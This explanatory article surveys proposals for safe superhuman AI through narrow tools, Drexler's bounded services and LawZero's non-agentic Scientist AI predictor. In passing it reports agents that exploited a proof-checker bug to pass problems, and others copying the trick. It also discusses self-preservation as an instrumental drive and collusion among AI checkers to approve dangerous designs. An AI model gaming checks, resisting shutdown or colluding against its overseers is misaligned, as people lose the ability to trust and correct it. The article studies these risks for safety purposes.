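# Whether narrow or non-agentic superhuman AI can be safe

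## What "narrow", "oracle" and "agent" mean

Narrow AI and non-agentic AI are two proposed ways to get superhuman results without building a machine that pursues aims of its own. A narrow system is competent in only one domain, however strong it is there. A non-agentic system may know about almost everything, but it does not choose its outputs to bring about particular effects. Some researchers hope that either restriction would give people most of the scientific benefit of advanced AI with far less of the danger. Others think that a system could not solve hard problems within these restrictions, or that people would remove them. They disagree, for example, about whether a machine could design medicines better than any person without pursuing aims of its own.

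A small part of this already exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts the company's program AlphaFold as superhuman at one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which it does more accurately than the most capable scientists. Nobody seriously fears AlphaFold, but predicting a protein's shape is only one step in developing a drug. Somebody still has to pick the disease, find a molecule, and work out how it affects the liver. A machine that did all of that would need much wider knowledge and perhaps the ability to plan, and it might not keep the features that make AlphaFold harmless.

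### Breadth, goals and affordances

Talk of "powerful AI" tends to run together three properties that can vary separately.

Breadth of competence is the range of tasks a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it from mastery of a single task, with no transfer even to closely related ones, up to the whole range of human cognitive work. A general system is near the top of that scale and can learn and reason across most domains in which people work. The range of tasks a system can do is independent of how well it does them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a protein-folding predictor or a pocket calculator.

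Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's outputs are selected for the outcomes they lead to. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, describes it as breaking a symmetry, in that a goal-directed system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. In LawZero's examples, a bathroom scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code.

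Four kinds of system show how far the properties come apart.

| System | Breadth | Goal-directedness | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Present: it picks moves that lead to wins | Legal moves |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific task | Little or none | Printing coordinates |
| Question-answering system | Many domains | Disputed, and dependent on training | Text that a person reads |
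| Coding agent | Many domains | Present: it works towards a finished task | Files, commands, often the internet |

The question-answering system is the hardest to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that developers can easily make it so. They can put it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model, passes on its outputs and may give it tools. They can also tune it to follow instructions, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs led to a higher reward. Developers have generally done some of this to commercial chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the goals of ChatGPT-3.5 as more complex than those of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because the chatbot responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. But that rating measures what a system can do for a user,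 and a system could score well without having any preferences of its own.

The last two rows of the table can describe the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one model may have very different profiles depending on the tools and scaffold built onto it. With the right scaffold, a model can now complete large projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

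### What a system without aims would lack

Defenders of non-agentic systems usually say that these systems would lack desires, self-reflection and consequentialist reasoning. These terms come from human psychology and need to be translated into properties a programmer could look for.

A program without desires has no ranking of states of the world as better or worse, and knowledge alone does not supply one. A commenter on the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Chess and suicide chess have nearly the same rules but opposite aims, so knowing exactly how the pieces move does not determine which result to play for.

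LawZero's overview gives the more exact example of a classifier, which some arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose a classifier gives a probability *p* that a compound is toxic, and the evidence supports 10%. The standard training penalty is −log *p* if the compound turns out toxic and −log(1−*p*) if it does not. The average penalty is then −0.1 log *p* − 0.9 log(1−*p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.1, the probability the evidence supports. Doubling the weight on toxic compounds changes the average to −0.2 log *p* − 0.9 log(1−*p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Fornasiere and colleagues count that tilt as a preference and the unweighted classifier as having none. It is a preference only in a very minimal sense, since the tilted classifier does nothing to make compounds toxic, and a hospital might reasonably want it. But the example shows that a programmer could look for a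 desire in whatever pulls the output away from what the evidence supports.

Whether a system can reflect on itself is a separate question. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post from the time of the early language model GPT-2, proposes a predictor whose model of the world has no concept of "me". It might learn from news stories that an AI project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico without identifying that project as itself. To get a cancer treatment, a user would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, then read the treatment from that scenario.

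Commenters mostly accepted that this would be safe but doubted that anyone could build it. A system that affects the world predicts better if its model includes that fact, so training might produce a self-model anyway, and one critic saw no way to tell in advance whether it had. Another pointed to evolution, which has no self-model but still produces things that preserve and copy themselves. The analogy is loose, but it shows that a system without a self-model does not necessarily lack goals.

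Consequentialist reasoning means choosing among actions or plans by predicting and comparing their effects. A chess engine is a simple example. It generates candidate moves, works out the likely replies and plays the move with the best predicted result. A program can know a great deal about consequences without reasoning this way, as long as the predicted effects of its answers never determine which answer it gives. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a good predictor must understand what actions lead to, including the effects of its own published estimates.

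This is harder to verify than it sounds, because useful programs search through options. Software that compares a billion molecules to find the one that binds best also predicts and chooses, though only among molecules. *Superintelligence 16*, a set of discussion notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, interprets him as saying that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and asks whether he is right.

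### Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools and simulators

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that book. According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, Bostrom sorts advanced AI into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly for very long-range objectives. For example, an oracle asked which compound would shrink a tumour would name one. A genie told to make the compound would run the laboratory until it was made. A sovereign told to reduce cancer would decide for itself which laboratories, patients and laws to deal with next.

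Bostrom sees little difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks each caste of AI could more or less emulate the others. He argues that the castes have nearly the same ultimate capabilities and differ mainly in how people keep control of them.

The word "oracle" is ambiguous because it limits what a system can do but leaves its goals open. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be a mere instrument or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie. Genewein and colleagues say that a question-answering language model in contact with a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text. An oracle also doesn't have to be general. Bostrom gives the calculator as an example of a narrow oracle, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) applies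 the term to systems that only do mathematics.

A tool AI computes and displays options for a person, who decides and acts. Researchers publicly debated this idea in 2012, and the term's meaning has since changed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses it for systems that combine general-purpose AI with narrow AI and guaranteed control, including "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Because this sense includes agents, defending tool AI so defined does not amount to defending systems without goals.

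A simulator is a predictive model that can imitate many characters or processes without being any of them. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a model of human text often behaves like an agent simply because it imitates humans, who are agents. If someone prompts it with the opening of a story about a scheming chemist, it will continue the story with more scheming, but this doesn't imply that the model has a scheme of its own.

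Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions of "agent" from computer science. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires a system to act in ways that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The safety debate is about agents in roughly this stronger sense, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others.

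### Why a goal's scope matters

Agency worries people because of instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final aim. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Omohundro (2008) had earlier warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. He added that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine's intelligence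 is no guarantee that its aims are decent.

Yet actual chess engines play far better than any human and don't stop people from closing the program. They are harmless even though they are goal-directed and reason about consequences. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project blog, attributes this to the engine's goal, which has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. The engine compares positions on a board, so it doesn't consider whether someone might unplug it. More computing power lets it search the same board more deeply.

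This seems right about chess engines, but it does not refute Omohundro. His robot has a goal about the world, where it can predict and affect plugs and hands, whereas an engine's goal is about a game. The blog post itself anticipates the objection about algorithms with a wider search space, and coding agents now have such a space. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove hard mathematical conjectures, which is about as close to a board game as real work gets. But the agents could also affect how their proofs were checked. One found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and many others copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

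So a machine that designs medicines could have a goal and still be safe, as long as the goal concerns only molecules. It could also be dangerous without an explicit goal, if an implicit one emerged. The two camps disagree about how likely each case is because they answer four questions differently.

One question is whether answering questions creates a reason to influence the world. A drug oracle's forecasts will change what happens next because doctors will act on them. Genewein and colleagues warn that a system that aims only to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to make the future, or its users' questions, more predictable. LawZero is trying to remove that incentive with Scientist AI, a predictor trained to estimate what is true with no stake in what follows. Another question is whether training can create goals that nobody specified, even when the training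 target is only accuracy.

A separate difficulty is that invention may require AI that is neither narrow nor free of goals. AlphaFold learned from a large set of protein structures that scientists had already worked out. No comparable data exists for a new class of medicine, and finding one may take knowledge from across biology and chemistry, along with a deliberate search for whatever works.

A limited system may not stay limited, because anyone with access to a capable oracle can write a scaffold that acts on its answers. Genewein and colleagues accept that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but they still expect the most consequential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because keeping a human in the loop costs money and takes time.

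## The case for narrow tools and bounded services

The simplest proposal for safe superhuman AI is to confine each system to one kind of problem. A machine that took power from people would need a detailed model of the world, including that people run the data centre, that they answer to managers and laws, and that it is a program they could switch off. Supporters of narrow AI argue that a system with no model of people, institutions or itself can safely be made as capable as possible in a closed domain, because the added capability only improves its work in that domain. For example, improving a protein predictor would make its predictions more accurate but would not make it any more able to run a bank.

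### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

The usual examples are two programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its input describes a 19-by-19 board, including where the stones are and some facts that follow from the rules, such as how close a group is to capture. One neural network gives each legal move a probability, and another estimates who will win from a given position. A search program uses both to look ahead through likely continuations, then plays the move it has explored most. DeepMind first trained the move network to imitate strong human players, then had it play against earlier versions of itself. The only reward in those games was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

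AlphaGo therefore has the goal of winning, which, as *Keep the Future Human* notes, is what its developers trained it to do. But like a chess engine, it considers only positions on a board. A human player might notice that the opponent is tired and drag the game out, but AlphaGo's input doesn't include whether the opponent is tired. More computing power would help it win, but no legal move in Go obtains any, so training never rewarded trying to get it.

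AlphaFold is harmless for a different reason. Its main input is a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with the sequences of related proteins from other species. The related sequences help because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, as a change in one compensates for a change in the other. The network uses these patterns to predict which parts lie close together, then outputs coordinates for the atoms and an estimate of its own accuracy. The main training penalty grew with the distance between the predicted positions and the ones biologists had measured. The network's output could not change those measurements, so it could lower the penalty only by predicting better, and controlling a laboratory would not have helped.

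Both programs are safe because of how their developers set up the task. A narrow goal is safe only if the system's inputs and available actions are narrow too. Suppose someone trained a Go program that could also send its opponent messages, and still scored it only on wins. Threats and distractions might help it win, so it could learn to send them even though its goal was still just to win at Go.

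Few people dispute that AlphaFold meets this standard. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect general superhuman AI to kill everyone and want work on it halted, allow a possible exception for systems like AlphaFold. People disagree about how much more a system could do before it lost the features that make AlphaFold safe.

### Aguirre's three-part test

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that the danger lies in combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that are high in all three, and to let people build most other systems.

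The reasoning is that a system lacking one of the properties still leaves some things that only people can do. A brilliant general adviser that can't act needs a person to carry out its advice. An autonomous Go champion can only play Go, and people can outwit an autonomous generalist that isn't very intelligent. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre counts systems with only one of the properties as the least problematic. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo. Systems with two of the three are more useful and riskier, and he says they will take major efforts to manage.

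He is careful not to call tools safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off someone's leg, but unlike the tiger, it won't attack anyone on its own. A narrow program for designing molecules could likewise help someone make a poison, a danger that a later section examines.

Aguirre doesn't only ask that a system lack a certain property. He also wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants any system that acts alone to come with a guarantee. This would be a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers give for other safety-critical machines. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre admits that extending this to large AI systems is a very ambitious plan.

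Aguirre acknowledges that this path is slower and that taking longer to cure all diseases is a real drawback. He accepts the delay because people can still build general AI later, once they know how to do it safely, whereas they may not get a second chance if they rush. This is a good argument for waiting if rushing is as dangerous as he believes, but it will not persuade a reader who thinks the risk is tiny. In March 2025, he judged tools only "probably" manageable, provided they stayed comparable in power to the best systems of the day. AI has advanced a good deal since then, so his judgment does not necessarily apply to current systems.

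### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has adopted much of this language. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new research team at Microsoft AI, the division he heads. He defines humanist superintelligence as extremely advanced AI that always serves people, and describes it as a set of systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects a series of such systems to be easier to control than one unbounded system.

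Microsoft was still competing to build advanced AI when it made the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence and had capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman formed the team as those restrictions ended.

His main example is medical diagnosis. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for its readers to solve, while human doctors managed about 20% at best. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI* relays a Reuters report that he saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years. The diagnostic result is impressive, but MAI-DxO is a weak example of a narrow system. Although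 its task is narrow, it is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models, and those models are general-purpose language models.

Suleyman's example of an AI companion fits the idea even less well. He wants everyone to have one that helps them through the day and challenges them when that is in their interest. To do that well, the companion would need a detailed model of its user, which is the kind of knowledge that makes people nervous about general AI.

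Microsoft's record since then is mixed. In January 2026 Suleyman argued for containing AI before trying to align it, meaning that developers should be able to enforce limits on a system before they rely on it to share human values. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026), he wrote that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". In June, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Several had narrow jobs, such as transcribing speech, but they also included a reasoning model and a coding agent. He also described a healthcare model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, and repeated that such systems "must remain tools".

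In an interview about the new models, Suleyman said that Microsoft had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier" and called the new ones building blocks of a superintelligence (eWeek, *Microsoft AI CEO*). By September he was attacking a competitor's methods, saying that the way Anthropic trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

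Microsoft is building domain-specific products, and its healthcare model is an example of the approach Suleyman described. But the company is still building general models too, and its record so far can't show whether narrow systems would be enough.

### The argument that specialists perform better

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that narrow AI systems are also better at their tasks than general ones. If so, the case for narrow AI would be easier to make to companies. Their co-author Yann LeCun is a pioneer of modern neural networks and a well-known critic of the current race to general AI.

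Goldfeder and colleagues argue from limited resources. If a developer splits a budget *E* evenly among *n* unrelated tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They connect this to the "no free lunch" theorem, a result from the 1990s which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They also cite negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, and they doubt that a system also trained to fold laundry would fold proteins as well.

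Dividing by *n* assumes that learning one task doesn't help a system with the others. That may be true of proteins and laundry, but it isn't true of chemistry and biology, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. The theorem is similarly limited because it covers every possible problem, including vast numbers of patternless ones that nobody will ever want to solve. A later section examines whether specialists keep pace with general systems.

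Microsoft's June announcement offers a little commercial evidence. The company says that a model it tuned for the spreadsheet program Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient, though this is a claim about its own product. Even if the claim holds up, the specialist is a broad model with extra training, so its focus on Excel doesn't show what else it can do.

More importantly, the paper is about performance and contains little about safety. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would be general in the sense used in this debate, whatever its designers call it. Their argument supports using specialized systems, but it gives no reason to build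 only those.

### Drexler's bounded services

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists where a job needs several. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already worked out such a plan in detail. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that "comprehensive AI services" could provide everything people want from general AI. Each service would do a bounded task. Together, the services would cover every task people want done and be as capable as a general superintelligence, without any single agent in charge.

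Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge, whereas the argument that began this section relies on the system's ignorance. His favourite example is machine translation. A perfect translator would have to understand human motives, sport, history and chemistry, because people write about all of them, but it would still take in text in one language and return text in another. This is an advantage for his proposal, because many useful jobs need wide knowledge. He leaves open how many other tasks are as clearly bounded as translation.

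The most important service in Drexler's scheme is the development of new services. He would divide this work among separate systems, whereas many discussions of superintelligence describe a single agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code to become smarter. Some systems would search for better learning algorithms, and others would use those algorithms to build and test products such as a translator or a chip designer. Experience with the products would guide the next round of development. Technology would improve faster and faster, but no system would be improving itself, and none would need a goal beyond its own stage of the work. He adds that pressure for efficiency would help keep components to their tasks, since a component that used computing power for anything else would score worse than one that didn't.

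Developers have only partly followed this path. They build specialised components, but much of the recent progress has come from single general models that can take on whole projects, such as the coding agents described in the previous section. Drexler's report shows that advanced AI could take the form of services, but most companies may still choose to build something else.

### Designing a drug as a chain of services

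Drexler discusses engineering design and biomedical research at length, and his method is easy to apply to a single drug. Suppose a hospital wants a pill for a rare kidney cancer.

| Service | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | The doctors' request in ordinary language | A clear description of the drug they want |
| Target finder | Research papers and genetic data | A ranked list of proteins the drug might block |
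| Structure predictor | The sequence of the chosen protein | The protein's shape |
| Specifier | The description and the shape | Numerical targets for binding, solubility and side effects |
| Molecule designer | The numerical targets | Molecules that meet them in simulation |
| Toxicity checker | One molecule | Predicted damage to the liver, heart and other organs |
| Synthesis planner | A molecule that passed | A recipe for making it |
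| Trial planner | Laboratory and animal results | Several possible trials, with costs and risks |

People make decisions between these steps. A scientist picks the protein, a laboratory manager decides which molecules are worth making, and an ethics board and a regulator decide whether patients may receive the drug. Drexler points out that spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use all need strong human oversight, which laws and institutional rules usually require. He treats this oversight as part of developing a drug, because a drug that patients and doctors don't want is a failed design.

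Drexler quotes a warning by Soares that a single agent whose goal is to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the goal rules this out. In the chain, by contrast, no service is scored on curing cancer. The toxicity checker's developers score it on whether its predictions match later laboratory measurements, so its score doesn't depend on whether the drug makes money or reaches patients, and kidnapping people would not improve it.

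The molecule designer does search for the best result, much as AlphaGo searches for a good move. It might find a molecule that only looks good because the simulation contains an error. That would waste money, but the laboratory would find out when it made and tested the molecule.

The most worrying omission from the table is the project manager. When a trial fails, something has to decide whether to try a new molecule, switch to a different protein or give up. Drexler includes project management among the research tasks that AI could automate. If a company scored an automated manager on approved drugs per dollar, the manager would have a reason to influence anything that affects approval, including the toxicity checks and perhaps the regulators. It would then look a lot like the agent the scheme was supposed to avoid.

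Drexler proposes keeping such decisions with people. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let somebody choose. He concedes that competition will push people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. But strategic decisions are usually slower, and people have good reasons to keep them. This argument is convincing for drug development, where a week spent thinking hardly matters in a ten-year programme, but less so for automated AI research, where a week's delay could matter to a company racing a competitor. A later section covers whether companies will keep people in these roles.

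### Whether the services would form an agent or collude

Critics of the plan worry that enough services connected together would be an agent. Drexler agrees that someone could build one this way. He writes that combinations of services could reproduce any behaviour of a unified general AI, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. He also takes seriously the possibility that an agent could arise this way by accident, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler systems.

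Drexler denies that it *must* happen. A common source of the belief that it must is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Drexler argues that this doesn't show that any sufficiently rational system, or group of systems, will try to maximise something across the whole world, because the conditions are very easy to meet. A program that acts only once, or does nothing, can't be inconsistent. The theorem also applies to individuals, and there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents into one. A group of rational agents can even end up with a result that is worse for every member than some alternative, whereas a single sensible agent would avoid such a result.

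He seems to be right about the theorem, but showing that services don't have to become an agent is much weaker than showing that they won't. He calls for more research on the conditions under which they would become one.

Another worry is that separate services might work together against people. Suppose the molecule designer proposes something dangerous and the toxicity checker knowingly approves it. They would need a hidden shared purpose, and whether training could produce one is discussed later. Drexler assumes for the sake of argument that individual systems may be untrustworthy, and asks what would make a conspiracy fail. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates his list of conditions and adds limits on communication. The last column applies the list to the drug example.

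| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In the drug chain |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Ten toxicity checkers check each molecule |
| A plot that survives defectors | A plot that one defector ruins | A single alarm stops the molecule |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | Checkers score points for finding flaws |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Checkers see the molecule and no messages |
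| Repeated decisions in view of others | Single decisions that others mostly can't see | Checkers keep no memory of past molecules |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Checkers don't know who else is checking |

Drexler argues that engineers would want most of what is in the middle column anyway, because several competing proposals and a range of critics produce better answers. The 2025 essay describes whole projects organised this way. AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise them, people choose a plan with AI advice, specialised agents carry out its steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

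The most important condition is that the checkers differ, because adding more of them helps only to the extent that they do. Suppose each checker has a one-in-two chance of hiding a fatal flaw. If ten checkers are independent, the chance that all of them hide it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the ten are copies of one model that behave identically, the chance is still one in two.

This is a problem in practice, because training a powerful model from scratch costs much more than reusing one. Microsoft says its seven models have "a shared foundation", with the same approach to data and the same evaluation framework. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the models more alike. Some of Drexler's other conditions also have drawbacks. The molecule designer would improve faster if the checkers explained their objections and remembered earlier attempts. His own plan for design systems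 includes a shared library of past designs, which could let information pass between systems that are supposed to be separate.

Paglieri and colleagues' study of theorem-proving agents gives some evidence for both sides. Cheating spread through the group without anyone planning it, but some agents objected, and in Drexler's scheme one such defector can be enough to undermine collusion. The agents could learn from each other's work, so the study did not test the more restrictive arrangement Drexler recommends.

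Some writers imagine systems so intelligent that they could secretly cooperate without communicating, because each would work out that others like it must exist. Drexler replies that such systems would also work out that some of the others have opposed objectives and a reason to expose a plot, so they would see that deception was risky. The reply is reasonable, but it requires at least one checker that does better by raising the alarm than by keeping quiet. Developers can train a checker to do so only if they can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. They can usually do this for a drug by running an experiment. It would be much harder for a plan whose flaws would take decades to appear, or for a new AI system whose design no human engineer understands.

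## The case for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Drexler's scheme depends on at least one checker reporting the flaws it finds. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build a system that people could trust in that role. Its design, the Scientist AI, is meant to understand as much of the world as possible, including people, their motives and other AI systems, so it is not narrow. LawZero still expects the system to be safe, because nothing in its training would give it a stake in the effects of its answers.

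Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, conceived the design, and he and his colleagues have published increasingly detailed versions since February 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed version, a partly mathematical safety argument released in June and revised in July.

### Predicting agents without being one

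Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods may produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be visible in the system's answers. A language model that learns to imitate people may also pick up their drives, including self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours whatever sways the rater.

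They propose to avoid this by separating two abilities that usually go together in people. One is predicting what agents will do and what will follow, and the other is choosing what to say to bring something about. A detective can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting the burglary to happen. Likewise, a predictor asked whether a chatbot will deceive its user needs to know a great deal about deception but doesn't need to deceive anyone.

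Fornasiere and colleagues compare a predictor with no stake in outcomes to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without regard for the person asleep under the tree. The comparison makes it plausible that such a predictor is possible, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would produce one. The network learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and the training process can introduce preferences too. LawZero changes the data to keep the system from absorbing the writers' aims, and restricts the training to keep it from adding new ones.

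Researchers who studied oracles earlier mostly assumed that a superintelligence already existed and might want to escape, and asked how to contain it. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system itself so that it probably never develops preferences.

### Turning "X" into "source S said X"

LawZero changes the training data through a process it calls contextualization. Every record must assert something that is either true or false, and must be labeled as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with where and when. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it would be recorded as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which is true if he said it. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation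 is labeled a communication act.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ explains gravity by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². A standard language model would train on that sentence directly and become slightly more likely to produce it. The contextualized version instead records that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

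The difference matters most when a falsehood is popular. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would make an ordinary model more likely to repeat the sentence, whereas a system trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who say it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Flat Earth Society would publish its claim that the Earth is flat with 95% probability whether or not it was true. By Bayes' rule, seeing the claim multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by 0.95/0.95 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. So would a million web pages that people would have written whether or not the claim was true. Now add a measurement that is a thousand times more likely if the Earth is round than if it is flat. If the odds started even, they are now 1,000 to 1 against a flat Earth.

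Testimony can still be strong evidence. Suppose a survey agency that checks its results has a 99% chance of reporting a curved Earth if the Earth is curved and a 1% chance if it isn't. Its report of a curved Earth then multiplies the odds that the Earth is curved by 99. The records include their sources so that the system can learn which sources are reliable.

### Inferring what is true

A doctor needs to know whether a drug works, not just who said that it does. So the system also has to infer how likely unconfirmed statements are to be true, such as "the Earth is flat" or "this compound damages the liver". Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables. When the data include a record of someone claiming X, the design requires "X is true" to be one of the candidate explanations. Others might be that the person was joking or was trying to sell something.

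Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations, because one fact can explain many records that would otherwise each need their own explanation. If a compound damages the liver, that fact explains the laboratory measurements, the complaints from doctors and the warning on the label.

The system should weigh whole explanations in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe each one as a causal model, a program that says how some things in the world cause others. Before seeing any data, each model gets a prior probability, *P*₀, which is higher for models with shorter descriptions. The dataset *D*ₙ, with *n* records, then raises the probability of models that explain the records well and lowers the rest. The result is the Bayesian posterior:

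*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ)

For a question *y* in a context *x*, the target answer is *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*). Once the prior and the data are fixed, this is a single number, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would like to happen.

Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly, because there are far too many possible models, so LawZero wants to train a neural network, the Predictor *Q*, to approximate it. The training objective must be zero when *Q* matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. LawZero would start *Q* from random weights, whereas many AI projects start from an existing language model.

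Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the effects of those answers. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, for example if it was trained on too little data.

They also want the Predictor to be cautious, meaning it should rarely be more confident than the posterior warrants. At one setting of their definition, a failure is any question on which *Q* gives a probability above 95% while the posterior gives one below 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that *Q* gets ever closer to the posterior on the questions people ask, which nearly implies the result. Whether a real network would get close enough with a practical amount of computing is an empirical question.

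### The Explainer

A neural network's immediate answer to a hard question resembles a hunch. To improve on it, the design adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. *Q* estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over the possibilities.

For example, suppose a hospital asks whether a compound will shrink a tumour, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the compound binds to the target protein". Using invented numbers, say *Q* assigns a 60% probability to binding, and a 50% chance of the tumour shrinking if the compound binds and 5% if it doesn't. That implies an overall chance of shrinking of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. If *Q*'s immediate answer was 90%, training would penalise the inconsistency. A person can also read the intermediate statement and dispute it, which is hard to do with a bare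 32%.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that only *Q* has to be neutral. The Explainer can produce slanted arguments because *Q* evaluates every step. They compare this to results in computer science in which a weak but trustworthy verifier benefits from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover.

The comparison works best if *Q* is accurate, because perfect probabilities would give the same average whichever statements the Explainer chose. If the probabilities are imperfect, a slanted choice of statements could bias the answer, much as a lawyer can mislead a jury by asking only certain questions.

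### Releasing or withholding an answer

A scaffold between the Predictor and its users controls which answers reach them. LawZero's scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses *Q* to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a particular harm, compared with giving no answer. People choose the harm in advance and can describe it in ordinary language.

The guardrail compares log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), because these register a large relative change in a small risk. Suppose *Q* puts the chance of harm at 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail withholds the answer. If answering raised the chance only to 0.15%, the increase would be about 0.41 and the system would answer. (These figures are also invented.)

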